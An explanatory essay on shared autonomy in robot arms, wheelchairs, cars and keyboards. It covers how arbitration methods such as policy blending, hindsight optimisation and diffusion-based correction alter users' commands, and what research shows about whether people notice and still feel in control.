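# Who decides when AI alters human actions: shared autonomy and nominal human control

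## When does a person only appear to be in control?

In shared autonomy, a person's commands and a machine's policy (the rule that determines its next move) jointly produce what a device does. Engineers build it into robot arms, powered wheelchairs, cars and surgical tools, and a phone keyboard that replaces misspelled words works similarly. The person starts the action, and other people usually treat it as hers, but sometimes she decides very little of what happens.

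In a hypothetical case, a woman uses a joystick to control a robot arm, with a canteen, a block and a cup on the table in front of her. She pushes the stick straight ahead. The arm moves forward, then veers to the cup and turns its hand to fit it. She presses a button, the fingers close, and the log records a successful grasp by the user. For *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers to pick up these same three objects with an arm whose software continually estimates which one the person wants. A push forward raises the estimated probability of whatever lies in that direction, and the software steers by the new estimate. The volunteers knew their two ways of controlling the arm only as "method1" and "method2" and were not told how either worked.

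The woman's log is accurate, but it would be the same in two very different situations. In one, she wanted the cup and could have had the canteen instead by pushing the stick a little. In the other, any push would have ended at the cup. The log would be the same even if she had wanted the block.

### Command, action and control

Three terms help tell these situations apart. The command is what the person inputs, such as the push straight ahead or the letters "teh" typed on a phone. The executed action is what the system does after combining the command with its own contribution, such as the curved path to the cup or the word "the" in the message. Arbitration is what engineers call the rule that sets how much the command and the system's contribution each count.

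Definitions of shared autonomy vary in breadth. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes it broadly, as a framework that distributes control authority between a human operator and an autonomous system. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) surveyed 55 systems under the older name "shared control" and define it more narrowly. Under their definition, the person and machine act on the same device through the same interface in real time, and their two signals are combined into one. In their example, a user mistakenly steers a powered wheelchair forward into traffic, and the chair turns right and follows the sidewalk.

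A silent modification is a change to a command that the system does not announce at the time. For example, a keyboard might replace one word with another without marking the change. The iPhone also corrects words by default, but since iOS 17 it briefly underlines each corrected word, and tapping the word brings up other options, according to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*. Cimolino and Graham describe a less visible case in surgery, a handheld instrument called Micron that filters the tremor out of a surgeon's hand movements before they reach the tip of the tool. The surgeon can feel in complete control even though the instrument is removing motion that she may not know she is making.

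This feeling is called the sense of agency, which Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, defines as the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. Someone who flips a light switch and sees the room brighten normally has it. The feeling doesn't always match actual control, and designers can adjust it. Cimolino and Graham give the example of an electrical strap on the forearm that closes a person's hand around a falling ruler faster than the person could unaided. If the hand closed before she noticed the ruler drop, the catch might not feel like her own. The strap therefore waits slightly, so that the catch still feels like hers but is faster than she could manage alone.

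A person has effective control when she can change the outcome by wanting and doing something different. A driver has effective control over her position on the road if turning the wheel harder puts the car where she wants it, whatever the lane assistant does. A person has nominal control when others record or regard her as the one acting although she has little effective control. Cimolino and Graham mention two aids in the video game *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe*, one that holds down the accelerator and one that steers the kart back when it is about to leave the track. With both switched on, a small child can do almost nothing with the controller and the game will still list a finishing place beside her name.

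The woman at the joystick could be in either position. We can't tell which from the log, because it doesn't show what the arm would have done if she had wanted the canteen and acted accordingly.

### After, during and before the command

A machine can intervene in an action at three points. Autocorrection intervenes after the command, replacing a word the person has finished typing. *Gekku Aim*, a racing game for children with cerebral palsy that Cimolino and Graham include in their survey, works the same way. The player points roughly towards an opponent and fires, and at the last moment the software overrides the shot and aims at the nearest opponent. The player sees a hit, but if the software picked the wrong opponent, she can only fire again. When a machine intervenes this late, the person can dispute the change only by taking another action.

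Steering assistance can act while the person is still giving the command. The driver turns the wheel with her hands while the lane assistant turns the same wheel with a motor. Engineers call it haptic shared control when both apply force to one wheel or stick and each can feel the other's force. The text of UN Regulation No. 79 on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, describes a "corrective steering function" that changes the steering angle to stop the car from leaving its lane. It adds that the driver can override the assistance at any time by deliberate action, for instance to avoid an object in the road. In some cars, then, the driver has a chance to notice the push and resist it before the car changes course. But Cimolino and Graham also found a lane assistant that ignores the driver's command when following it might break a lane-keeping or stability limit, which makes it more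 like the keyboard than like other steering assistance.

Writing suggestions appear before the user gives any command. According to Apple, predictive text on an iPhone suggests the next word or phrase based on the user's past conversations, writing style and websites she has visited. A writing assistant may suggest the whole next sentence. If the user taps a suggestion, the phone executes her command exactly, but the suggestion may have changed what she wanted to say.

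*Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (Kong, 2026) divides this sense into three levels: the experience of forming and committing to an intention, of moving one's body, and of bringing about an effect in the world. Researchers have mostly studied effects and, to a lesser extent, movements. Kong argues that generative AI acts on the intention, so a person may rightly feel that she pressed the button even though the AI has already influenced her choice to press it.

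One objection is that books, friends and advertisements shape intentions too, and nobody says that a friend who recommends a restaurant controls where you eat. Kong replies that a book stays the same whoever reads it, whereas these systems adapt to what the user has just said and refine their suggestions while she is still deciding. This distinguishes them from books, but a talkative friend does much the same. Cimolino and Graham would exclude suggestions from shared control altogether. Their example is a map application that suggests a destination based on the driver's calendar but does not drive the car.

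Excluding writing assistants from this discussion seems too strict. A driver who accepts a suggested destination still controls every turn on the way there, but a writer who accepts a suggested sentence has nothing left to write in that sentence, and the words are the machine's. However, the usual check fails for writing assistants. Anyone with the data can measure how far a robotic arm's movement differs from the joystick command, while comparing a writer's tap with the sentence that appeared shows no gap.

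### How this differs from approving a proposal

Much of the debate about human control over AI concerns a different arrangement, in which the AI proposes an action and a person approves it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such cases by the person's causal role. The person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution, as when their approval is required. The person is a switch if the system goes ahead by default but they can step in to stop or change the result, as when they have a short window for a veto. Baum and Laux also warn that a person can be a gate without overseeing the process, for example by clicking "approve" on every decision without any real judgement.

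When a person approves a machine's proposal, others can inspect the proposal on its own and identify when she agreed to it. Shared autonomy usually allows neither, because the person starts pushing, steering or typing and the machine adds to what she has already begun. The action therefore looks like hers from the outset, to onlookers and quite possibly to herself, and people may never ask whether she agreed to the machine's part.

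A user can be a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms, and still not control where a robot goes. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) describes a robot arm that moves only while the user is working the joystick, which makes her a gate. The joystick sets the arm's speed, except very near the goal. The direction comes from a mixture of her command and the machine's, and at the highest level of assistance it comes from the machine alone. At that setting she could push left, right or backwards, and the arm would still move towards its goal, a can of tomato paste. She could decide only when it moved, how fast, and whether it stopped short.

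The woman with the joystick also loses control in a different way from the official with the rubber stamp, who could do better by reading the file. She may be concentrating hard and correcting constantly, and more effort would not change the arm's direction.

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes systems in which the AI decides and people supply corrections from systems in which a person decides and the AI helps. A video recommender is an example of the first kind. In a hypothetical example of the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, the software warns that the patient is diabetic, and the physician weighs the warning before keeping or changing the prescription. The paper also places driving in dense city traffic, with help for lane changes and collision avoidance, in the second category.

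That is a reasonable description of who ought to be in charge. But the physician reads the warning and thinks before she writes the prescription herself. A driver whose wheel turns under her hands has no such pause, because the machine's advice is the turn of the wheel itself. Natarajan and colleagues also point out that where the person is in charge, the system would exist without the AI. That is true of driving but not of someone who needs the AI to work a robot arm, and it would be odd to conclude that she is therefore not in charge when she uses the arm to eat.

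### Why people build such systems

The best argument for shared autonomy is how hard it is for a disabled person to steer a robot arm directly. A robot hand can move in three directions and rotate in three more, but an ordinary joystick controls only two or three of these six at a time. With a two-way stick, the user has to press a button repeatedly to switch between three modes just to reach a cup. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes home interviews and observations with participants, most of whom could operate only one or two independent directions of movement. They wanted time alone without a caregiver, but they were wary of the failures of fully autonomous robots and wanted always to be in control. The research team developed a shared-control arm that the user steers with head movements. The software suggests how those movements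 should map onto the arm, and arrows on a small head-worn display show the user what the robot is about to do.

A changed command can also serve the person's goal better than the original. A surgeon's tremor is strictly part of her command, because her hand inputs it, but she doesn't intend it. The tremor can be far larger than the structures she is working on. Filtering it out brings the executed action closer to her intention and gives her more effective control than an ordinary instrument does. Autocorrect does the same on a smaller scale when it changes "teh" to "the".

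How much designers let a system alter a user's commands depends on how much they trust the user. Cimolino and Graham observe that smart wheelchairs are designed on the assumption that users will make mistakes, so interpreting their intentions is better than obeying their commands. Surgical robots filter and guide the surgeon's movements, but their designers regard the surgeon as the final authority and do not let the robot act on her behalf. In *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025) state the ideal for the field as a whole, which is that the human leads by setting the goals, monitoring the system and overriding it when necessary. On this view, a person can hand over the fine movements and still be the one who decides.

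The weak point of this assistance is that the software has to infer the user's goal. Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not have this information in advance and that asking the user is often impractical, because there is no short list of places to put down an object or of sizes for a bite of food. When the software infers correctly, the arm veers where the woman would have steered it with a better joystick. When it infers wrongly, the same assistance takes the arm to the wrong object, and it may do so more smoothly and persistently the higher the probability it assigns to that goal. Whether she still has effective control then depends on whether she can notice the mistake and override the assistance.

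### A matter of degree

Nominal control is a matter of degree. Farhadi and colleagues describe a continuum from full human control to full machine control, but a person's share of the movement is often a poor measure of how much control she has. The tremor filter adjusts every movement the surgeon makes, yet she remains in charge of the operation. A keyboard can send a visitor to the wrong street by changing one letter of an address in a message.

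A person can also control one part of an action fully and another part hardly at all. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Control over intentions varies too. Baum and Laux ask whether a person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. A surgeon who sees tissue through a computer-generated overlay clearly could not, but it is less clear whether an analyst with years of exposure to a predictive model could. A writer with a screen full of suggestions may be closer to the analyst.

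A person's position on this scale depends on fairly practical conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which deals with far larger systems, argues that placing a human in the decision chain does not establish control. People also need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop or limit what is happening. The same requirements apply to someone using a joystick or a steering wheel, who has less information when the system changes their input without telling them and less time to respond when the change comes late.

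Official records and rules tend to treat control as something a person either has or lacks. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, also on EUR-Lex, states that such systems help the driver but do not take over the driving completely, "thus the responsibility remains with the driver". It also requires that the assistance not impair the driver's control over the vehicle. But the inference from partial assistance to responsibility assumes that whatever control the driver keeps is enough, and that control can vary from one bend to the next. She may be able to overrule the car with a light turn of the wheel, or she may have half a second to react and no idea that the motor is steering.

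## How does a machine change a command before carrying it out?

A machine that helps a person move something has to estimate what the person is trying to do and then determine how far to depart from their command. Robotics researchers have proposed several rules for the second step. Each rule has a setting that fixes the machine's authority, so whoever chooses the setting largely decides, before the person gives a command, how much that command can affect the movement.

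### Averaging two commands

The simplest rule is a weighted average, which Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call policy blending:

executed action = α × machine's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The machine's command is the next movement the software would make if it were heading for the inferred goal alone. The assistance weight α is the machine's share of the command carried out, from 0 (person only) to 1 (machine only).

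Suppose the woman pushes the stick straight ahead while the software infers that she wants the cup, which lies 60° to the right. Both commands are for the same speed. Hers is 1 unit forward, and the machine's is 0.5 forward and 0.87 to the right. At α = 0.25, the weighted average is 0.875 forward and 0.22 to the right, so the arm moves about 14° to the right of where she pushed. The angle grows to 30° at α = 0.5 and about 46° at α = 0.75. The arm also slows down, because commands in different directions partly cancel. At α = 0.5, it moves at 87% of the speed of either command, and if she pushed directly away from the cup, it would stop.

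If α stays at 0.75 and the software keeps aiming at the cup at full speed, she can't turn the arm more than about 19° from the machine's direction, however she pushes. If the canteen is further round than that, she can't steer towards it. Below α = 0.5 she can send the arm in any direction, though slowly in some. So as α grows, she loses most of her effective control over direction just above 0.5.

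In practice, α rarely stays fixed. Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, point out that many older methods are forms of policy blending that differ in how they set α. In some, the machine always controls one aspect of the movement, so α is 1 for that aspect. In others, α jumps when the arm comes close to the goal or to a preset path. A more cautious method raises α with the probability of the inferred goal, up to a maximum.

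For their own experiment they made α depend on the machine's confidence, which they defined by distance:

confidence = 1 − d/D, or 0 if that is negative

Here d is the distance to the target of the machine's policy, and D is the distance at which confidence falls to zero. If D is one metre, confidence is 0.2 at 80 centimetres and 0.8 at 20 centimetres. The "timid" version of the system raised α as confidence rose, up to a limit, so the user always kept some control. The "aggressive" version took over as soon as confidence passed a minimum. Which version users preferred depended mostly on whether the machine had identified the right object.

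A robot that judges by distance alone will often pick the wrong object. If a hand passes ten centimetres from the block on its way to the cup, the robot assigns a confidence of 0.9 to the block. Dragan and Srinivasa deliberately caused this mistake in the experiment. They asked users to reach for the farther of two objects and, in some trials, gave the robot a policy of heading for the nearer one.

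A better estimate uses the whole path so far. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, compare the user's path with the most efficient path to each object, the one that minimizes a measure that can be as simple as the sum of squared speeds along the way. An object's probability falls exponentially with the size of the detour her path would be for someone who wanted that object. If the cup and the canteen start out equally likely, and her path is the most efficient one to the cup but would be a detour of one unit on that measure for the canteen, the cup's probability rises to 0.73. The formula also includes a prior, the probability of each object before she has moved, which matters a good deal when her path is ambiguous.

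Designers usually choose the curve that turns confidence into α. The same paper mentions that the user could instead set α with a switch, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that α should depend on the robot's confidence in the user as well as in itself, and even on the particular user. In an exploratory study by Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project, people with and without spinal cord injuries described aloud how they wanted the function changed. A person who does this chooses how much control she has, though she may still have little say over a given movement.

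### When the average is unsafe

Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, objects to policy blending because averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. For example, a wheelchair user approaching a pillar steers to pass one metre to the left of its centre, while the software plans to pass one metre to the right. Both routes are safe because the chair needs only 70 centimetres of clearance. If α, the weight given to the software's plan, is 0.5, the average goes straight into the pillar. At α = 0.75, the chair aims half a metre to the right of centre and still hits it.

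For this pillar, only values of α below 0.15 or above 0.85 avoid a collision. Trautman describes this as a dilemma for the designer. If the weights are close, the result is unsafe. If the machine's weight is much larger, it overrides the person's safe choice, and if the person's weight is much larger, she gets hardly any help.

A real wheelchair replans as it moves, so the software might switch to the user's side of the pillar before the chair reaches it, but the averaging rule doesn't make it switch. A designer could add a collision check after the average, but the check would then have to choose a side, which the average was supposed to do.

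Trautman attributes the problem to blending software choosing its single best route before it takes the command into account. His alternative scores every safe route on safety, efficiency and agreement with the path the person seems to be taking. The left-hand route may be slightly worse on safety and efficiency, but it matches the user's steering so much better that the software chooses it, and the chair passes safely on the left.

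In this scheme, a parameter γ sets how far the machine's path may stray from the person's. Trautman proves that the scheme reduces to policy blending if the software takes the command literally and has only one plan, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. The machine's share is then γ/(γ + σ), where σ is the variance of that bell curve, so its plan counts for less when the uncertainty is greater. With γ = 1 and σ = 3, the share is 0.25. He also proves that when either the person or the machine has more than one plausible plan, the average is in general no longer the best combination of agreement, safety and efficiency. He carried out no experiments, but the pillar example does not depend on any.

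One repair keeps averaging the person's and machine's commands but changes how much weight each gets. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, train software to recognise decision points, such as two ways round an obstacle or two candidate goals, and to give the person more authority there. The person can then choose which way to go while the machine helps with the rest of the manoeuvre. This division seems sensible because the person may have a good reason to prefer one side of an obstacle, while the machine has none.

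### Helping before the goal is clear

Many assistance systems predict the person's goal and start helping only once one goal is probable enough. In a cluttered kitchen, that may not happen until the hand is almost at the cup and the person has already done the hard part.

Javdani and colleagues wanted a robot arm that could help earlier. They treat the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when something important is hidden, in this case the user's goal. Computing an exact solution would take too long while someone is using the joystick, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimisation.

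After a command changes the probabilities of the goals, the software calculates, for each movement the arm could make next, the total penalty for finishing the task if the goal were the cup, then if it were the canteen, and so on. It averages these penalties, weighting each by the probability of its goal, and makes the movement with the lowest average. It repeats this process with the next command.

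Suppose there are only two objects, the cup ahead on the right and the canteen ahead on the left. Moving straight ahead leaves a cost of 10 whichever the woman wants. Veering towards the cup leaves 9 if she wants the cup and 12 if she wants the canteen. When both are equally likely, veering towards either leaves an average cost of 10.5, so the arm goes straight ahead. This already helps her, even though the software has no information about which object she wants. The arm starts to turn towards the cup once the probability that she wants it exceeds two thirds. At a probability of 0.8, for example, veering towards the cup leaves an average cost of 9.6.

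The approximation assumes the goal will become known after the next step, so the software never moves just to find out what the user wants. A human helper might pause between the two objects to see which way she pushed, but this method gives no value to such a pause.

In hindsight optimisation, designers set the machine's authority through the cost function and how strongly each command shifts the probabilities of the user's possible goals, rather than through a blending weight α. They can also add a penalty for departing from the command, which keeps the arm's movement closer to it. Without that penalty, the command serves only as evidence about the user's goal, so two different commands that left the same probabilities would produce the same movement.

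### The nearest acceptable action

Another family of methods changes the command only as much as needed to make it good enough. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use software that learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Their main test is *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site with side thrusters and a main engine. Only the player can see the flags that mark the site, so the software has to work out where to go from what the player does.

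At each moment the software scores the six possible actions, which combine left, right or no thruster with the engine on or off. It discards every action that scores too far below the best one, then picks the remaining action most like the player's command. A tolerance (α in the paper) sets the cut-off. If the scores run from 0 for the worst action to 10 for the best, a tolerance of 0.6 puts the cut-off at 4, so a command that scores 5 goes through unchanged. A tolerance of 0.2 puts the cut-off at 8, so the software replaces that command, perhaps with one that keeps the player's choice of thruster but switches the engine on.

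This avoids Trautman's problem for each individual action, because the resulting action is always one the software has scored as acceptable, never a compromise between two. It also keeps the player's commands useful. Reddy and colleagues note that people controlling something in real time rely on seeing what their own actions do, and that they will give worse commands if the system keeps ignoring them.

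The researchers set the tolerance themselves, choosing 0.6 for human players based on their judgement of the game's difficulty and an average player's skill. When a player pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the software took the action it scored highest. The researchers had to add a key for deliberately doing nothing, because a player who let go of the keys to coast would otherwise have handed control of the spacecraft to the software.

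In a second test, with a real quadrotor drone, the tolerance was 1 whenever the user gave a command and 0 when she didn't, so her commands and the machine's were never mixed. Full control passed back and forth between them, which engineers call traded control, although here it could switch from one moment to the next. This suited the task because the user knew which object the camera should face and the software could land the drone.

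In simulations, the best tolerance depended on the player. A player who only signalled the direction of the landing site did best with a tolerance of 0, while players who reacted slowly or sometimes pressed the wrong key did best at around 0.5. The paper presents the tolerance as something users could adjust, but its human players were not given that option.

Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, apply a similar idea to controls that vary smoothly, where there is no short list of actions to choose from. The machine carries out the person's command plus a correction, called a residual. The software learns to make corrections as small as possible while keeping an overall score for safe behaviour above a threshold. In their experiments, the score was based on avoiding crashes and did not account for where the person wanted to go.

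Keeping the correction small prevents the software from avoiding collisions by simply cancelling every command and leaving the car standing still. Schaff and Walter argue that with small corrections, the person remains responsible for every decision about where to go and can change her mind or invent a goal the designers never thought of. For example, a driver could turn into a parking space even if the software had no concept of parking.

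The researchers choose both the safety score and the threshold, d. Raising d increases safety but requires larger corrections. The requirement applies to the average over many attempts, so the software can still change a command unnecessarily or fail to correct one that needed it. The software also learns its corrections alongside a simulated person, so they may not suit real people who behave differently.

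Both of these methods leave a good command unchanged, which averaging does not. At α = 0.5, a blending system changes a safe push as much as a dangerous one if both differ from the machine's plan by the same angle. A person using a nearest-action system also has a clearer idea of which decisions are still hers. She decides everything except what the software scores as unacceptable, so her effective control depends on how sensible those scores are.

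*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (Oh, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes software that divides authority between person and machine differently from place to place, rather than using one setting for the whole task. The software measures how sharply the machine's own policy changes around the arm's current position. In open space the policy changes little, and the person's command passes nearly unchanged. Near an obstacle or a goal the policy changes quickly, and the software stretches the command in one direction, as a groove guides a ball. When several goals remain plausible, the person again gets more authority.

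### Rebuilding a command from noise

Image generators often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, apply the same technique to commands. They first train a model on recordings of expert behaviour, such as landings at many different sites, leaving out the expert's goal in each recording. The model learns what competent actions look like in a given situation, but not which goal to prefer.

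When a person gives a command, the software adds a set amount of random noise to it. A model then removes the noise step by step, and each step moves the command towards what an expert might have done. If the software adds only a little noise, most of the original command remains and the model makes only small corrections. If it adds enough noise to erase the command, the model generates a new action that looks expert but has no connection to what the person did.

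The forward diffusion ratio γ sets how much noise is added to the command. At 0 the command is unchanged, and at 1 none of it remains. Yoneda and colleagues give a mathematical limit on how much the executed action can differ from the command. This limit holds with high probability and loosens as γ grows. They chose γ themselves, using 0.4 for two spacecraft tasks and 0.2 for a task in which a robot arm pushes a block into one of two zones.

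A simple test shows the effect of setting γ too high. A simulated user tried to move a dot to the left-hand of two goals. Without assistance, it succeeded in two out of ten attempts and ran out of time in the rest. With moderate values of γ, it reached the left-hand goal in the vast majority of attempts. Near γ = 1, the user no longer had any influence. The dot moved smoothly and always reached a goal in time, but in about half of the attempts it was the right-hand one. Someone who judged the system only by how smoothly it moved and whether it finished in time would have preferred this setting.

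The block-pushing results raise the same problem at the lower setting of 0.2. When a simulated user gave no command, the machine still usually finished the task. The block ended in the correct zone in 41% of attempts and in the wrong zone in about half, and time ran out in only 7%. A simulated expert reached the correct zone in 95% of attempts with assistance and 99% without it. Assistance was far more useful to users that made many errors. In *Lunar Lander*, a simulated pilot whose command was random 30% of the time landed successfully in 21% of attempts alone and 68% with help.

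The method also assumes that the recordings include what the person wants to do. If no expert ever pushed the block to the edge of the table, the model will tend to pull a command to push it there back towards one of the zones, and a higher γ makes this pull stronger. Schaff and Walter's system would let the command through as long as the movement was safe.

### What α means in each paper

A high α can mean opposite things in different papers, so anyone comparing these systems has to check how each paper defines α.

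| Method | Setting that governs the machine's authority | What α means there |
|---|---|---|
| Policy blending (Dragan and Srinivasa) | α: higher gives the machine more | The machine's share of the executed action |
| Joint planning (Trautman) | γ: higher lets the machine stray further | The weight of each path the person might be taking |
| Nearest acceptable action (Reddy and colleagues) | α: higher gives the machine less | Tolerance for the person's command |
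| Residual correction (Schaff and Walter) | d: higher demands a better safety score | Learning rates during training |
| Diffusion (Yoneda and colleagues) | γ: higher gives the machine more | Part of the schedule for adding noise |

An α of 0 means no assistance in policy blending but the most assistance in Reddy and colleagues' method. Even when raising either of two settings increases assistance, equal values don't mean equal assistance. An assistance weight of 0.4 means that 40% of the movement comes from the machine, but a diffusion ratio of 0.4 means only that the noising process ran 40% of the way. How much of the command survives that depends on the noise schedule and the model.

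### Autocorrection as the same inference

A keyboard can't average, because there is no word halfway between "ill" and "I'll". It has to pick one. To do so it can use the same kind of inference as the robot arm, treating the typed letters as imperfect evidence of the word the person had in mind:

P(intended | typed) ∝ P(typed | intended) × P(intended)

The left side is the probability that the person meant a certain word, given what she typed. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the keyboard calculates the right side for each candidate word, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(intended) is the prior, which is how common the word is in general or after the words before it. P(typed | intended) is the likelihood, which is how often someone who meant that word would type those letters.

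Suppose a woman types "ill" and means it. The keyboard gives "ill" a prior probability of 0.1 and "I'll" a prior probability of 0.9, because people write "I'll" far more often. Someone who means "ill" types it correctly with probability 0.9. Someone who means "I'll" types "ill" with probability 0.3, since many people rely on the phone to add the capital and the apostrophe. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for "ill" and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "I'll". The total is 0.36, so the probability of "I'll" is 0.27/0.36, or 0.75. A keyboard that picks the more probable word therefore replaces her correctly typed "ill" with "I'll".

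The keyboard has worked as designed. If the numbers are accurate, people who type "ill" mean "I'll" 27 times out of 36, so replacing the word is right three times out of four. But it is wrong every time for people who mean "ill". A system can be right most of the time and still give no control to someone who wants the less common option, at least until she undoes the change.

The letters she typed favour "ill" by three to one, since 0.9 is three times 0.3. The prior favours "I'll" by nine to one, which outweighs the letters, so the keyboard chooses "I'll". If people who meant "I'll" left out the apostrophe with a probability of only 0.03, the same letters would favour "ill" by thirty to one, and the keyboard would leave them unchanged. If people were equally likely to type "ill" whichever word they meant, the letters would carry no information, and the probability of "I'll" would be 0.9,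 the same as the prior. The machine's prior has more influence on the outcome when the command provides weaker evidence.

Context can keep the keyboard from replacing her word by changing the prior. After "I feel", the keyboard might set the prior for "ill" at 0.8, which raises its final probability to 0.92. A designer can also make the keyboard more cautious by requiring a probability of, for example, 0.9 before it replaces a word. That threshold would have preserved "ill" in the first example too. It works much like the setting in the robot systems, but a user who can only switch autocorrection on or off cannot change it.

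*Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to steering a robot around obstacles. The software learns from recorded movements how a path usually continues, which gives it a prior over what the user will do next. It refines this prior in simulated runs that reward reaching a goal and penalise collisions. When a command arrives, the software combines it with the prior according to how noisy the control device is, then searches for the most probable movement that doesn't hit anything. The prior can hold several routes at once, so a command to go left of an obstacle makes the left-hand route more probable instead of shifting a right-hand route into the middle. This deals with Trautman's objection. The team tested the system with people using a keyboard and monkeys steering through brain implants.

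Song and colleagues also describe a problem that blending tends to hide, which arises when the robot is heading for one goal and the user's command suddenly points to another. The user may have changed her mind, or the device may have produced a stray signal. If the software filters the command out, it may take her somewhere she no longer wants to go, but if it follows every stray signal, it doesn't help her. Some earlier systems hand control back whenever the disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, but Song and colleagues point out that a large disagreement doesn't prove that the user meant it. Their system instead weighs the command against the prior, so its response depends on how much noise the designers expect from the device.

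This puts some users at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues note that the devices available to disabled people, such as chin joysticks and neural implants, typically give noisy signals. A well-designed system will therefore treat these users' commands as weak evidence and rely more on its prior than it would for someone with a steady hand and a good joystick. If the prior comes from past journeys, a user with an implant who wants to go somewhere new may have to repeat her command for some time before the robot turns.

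## Can people tell that a machine has altered what they did?

Someone who has to repeat a command before a robot turns has good reason to suspect that the software is interfering. The interference is harder to notice when the robot ends up doing what she wanted. In laboratory experiments, researchers have discarded up to half of people's key presses, moved the wrong finger of their virtual hands and braked their simulated cars for them. Participants often didn't notice these changes when the changes helped them, and sometimes felt more in control with the help than without it. But in other experiments, a machine's help made people feel less in control, even when it improved the result.

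### Prediction and success

Psychologists have two main explanations of the sense of agency. According to the comparator model, it comes from prediction. When a woman pushes a joystick, her brain uses the command it sends to her muscles to predict what she will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, the movement feels like hers. The feeling weakens as the mismatch grows, and past some threshold it disappears. Sato and Yasuda's *Illusion of sense of self-agency* found that the feeling depended largely on the size of this mismatch. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) describes an experiment by Farrer and colleagues in which a cursor moved at an angle to the joystick's direction. When the angle exceeded 50°, participants attributed the movement to someone else. The arm that veered towards the cup came close to that angle,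 at about 46°, when blending used an assistance weight (α) of 0.75.

According to the inferential account, people judge whether they were in control partly by whether they succeeded. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) calls this goal-directed inference. People assume that they would reach the goal if they were in control, so when they reach it, they conclude that they were. The reasoning is faulty, since someone else may have helped, but in ordinary life it probably gives the right answer most of the time. People can also infer control from having expected an action just before it happened. In an experiment by Wegner and colleagues, each participant stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind her held out his arms and followed a series of instructions to move them. Participants who heard each instruction in advance reported some control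 over the helper's hands.

The two accounts have different implications when a machine helps. When the arm veers towards the cup, the woman sees a movement she did not predict, so the comparator model implies that she will feel less in control. But she also gets the cup, so on the other account she may infer that she was in control all along.

Many researchers now think that both processes contribute. In Moore and Fletcher's theory of cue integration, which Limerick and colleagues summarise, each source of information counts in proportion to its reliability. If so, success should matter most when people can't easily predict what their commands will do.

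### How researchers measure the feeling

The simplest method is to ask participants after each attempt how much control they felt, often on a scale from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* warns that such reports may reflect what participants think the experimenter wants to hear. Participants who have just succeeded may also give a high rating because they are pleased with the result.

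An indirect method of measuring the sense of agency uses the perception of time. People tend to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together than they were, which psychologists call intentional binding. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In one block of trials they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was when they pressed it. In another they hear a tone and report where the hand was then. These reports give a baseline for trials in which the key press causes the tone. Suppose the tone follows the press by 250 milliseconds. If people place the press 20 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone 40 milliseconds earlier, they perceive a gap of 190 milliseconds. Experimenters take a larger reduction in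 the gap as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Some skip the clock and ask people to estimate the gap.

This method has the advantage that participants don't know what their answers reveal, but it may not measure agency at all. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found comparable binding when nobody had intended the action or its effect. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* points to research suggesting that binding depends on a link between cause and effect, whether or not anyone acted intentionally. The method also works best for short actions. Limerick and colleagues note that binding broke down beyond 650 milliseconds in a simple button-pressing task, though a flight-simulator experiment found it at 2,250 milliseconds.

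Binding and ratings may measure different things. Psychologists distinguish the immediate feeling of agency, which binding is supposed to capture, from the considered judgement that people express in ratings. Bergström and colleagues (2022) say it is unclear whether objective and subjective measures relate to control in the same sense. When two experiments disagree about whether assistance reduces the sense of agency, their use of different measures may be part of the reason.

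### More felt control with fewer commands obeyed

Wen and colleagues designed an experiment for which the two accounts lead to different predictions. Seventeen students steered a dot into a square in one corner of a screen as quickly as they could. The dot moved at a constant speed, and each press of the left or right key turned it by 10°. Each turn came 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds after the key press, with the delay fixed within a trial but varied between trials.

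In half the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, whenever the dot was heading within 90° of the square's direction, the computer ignored any key press that would turn it further away. For example, if the dot was heading 20° to the left of the square, pressing the right key worked and pressing the left key did nothing. The students knew that the dot would sometimes respond late or escape their control, but nobody told them that the computer would help.

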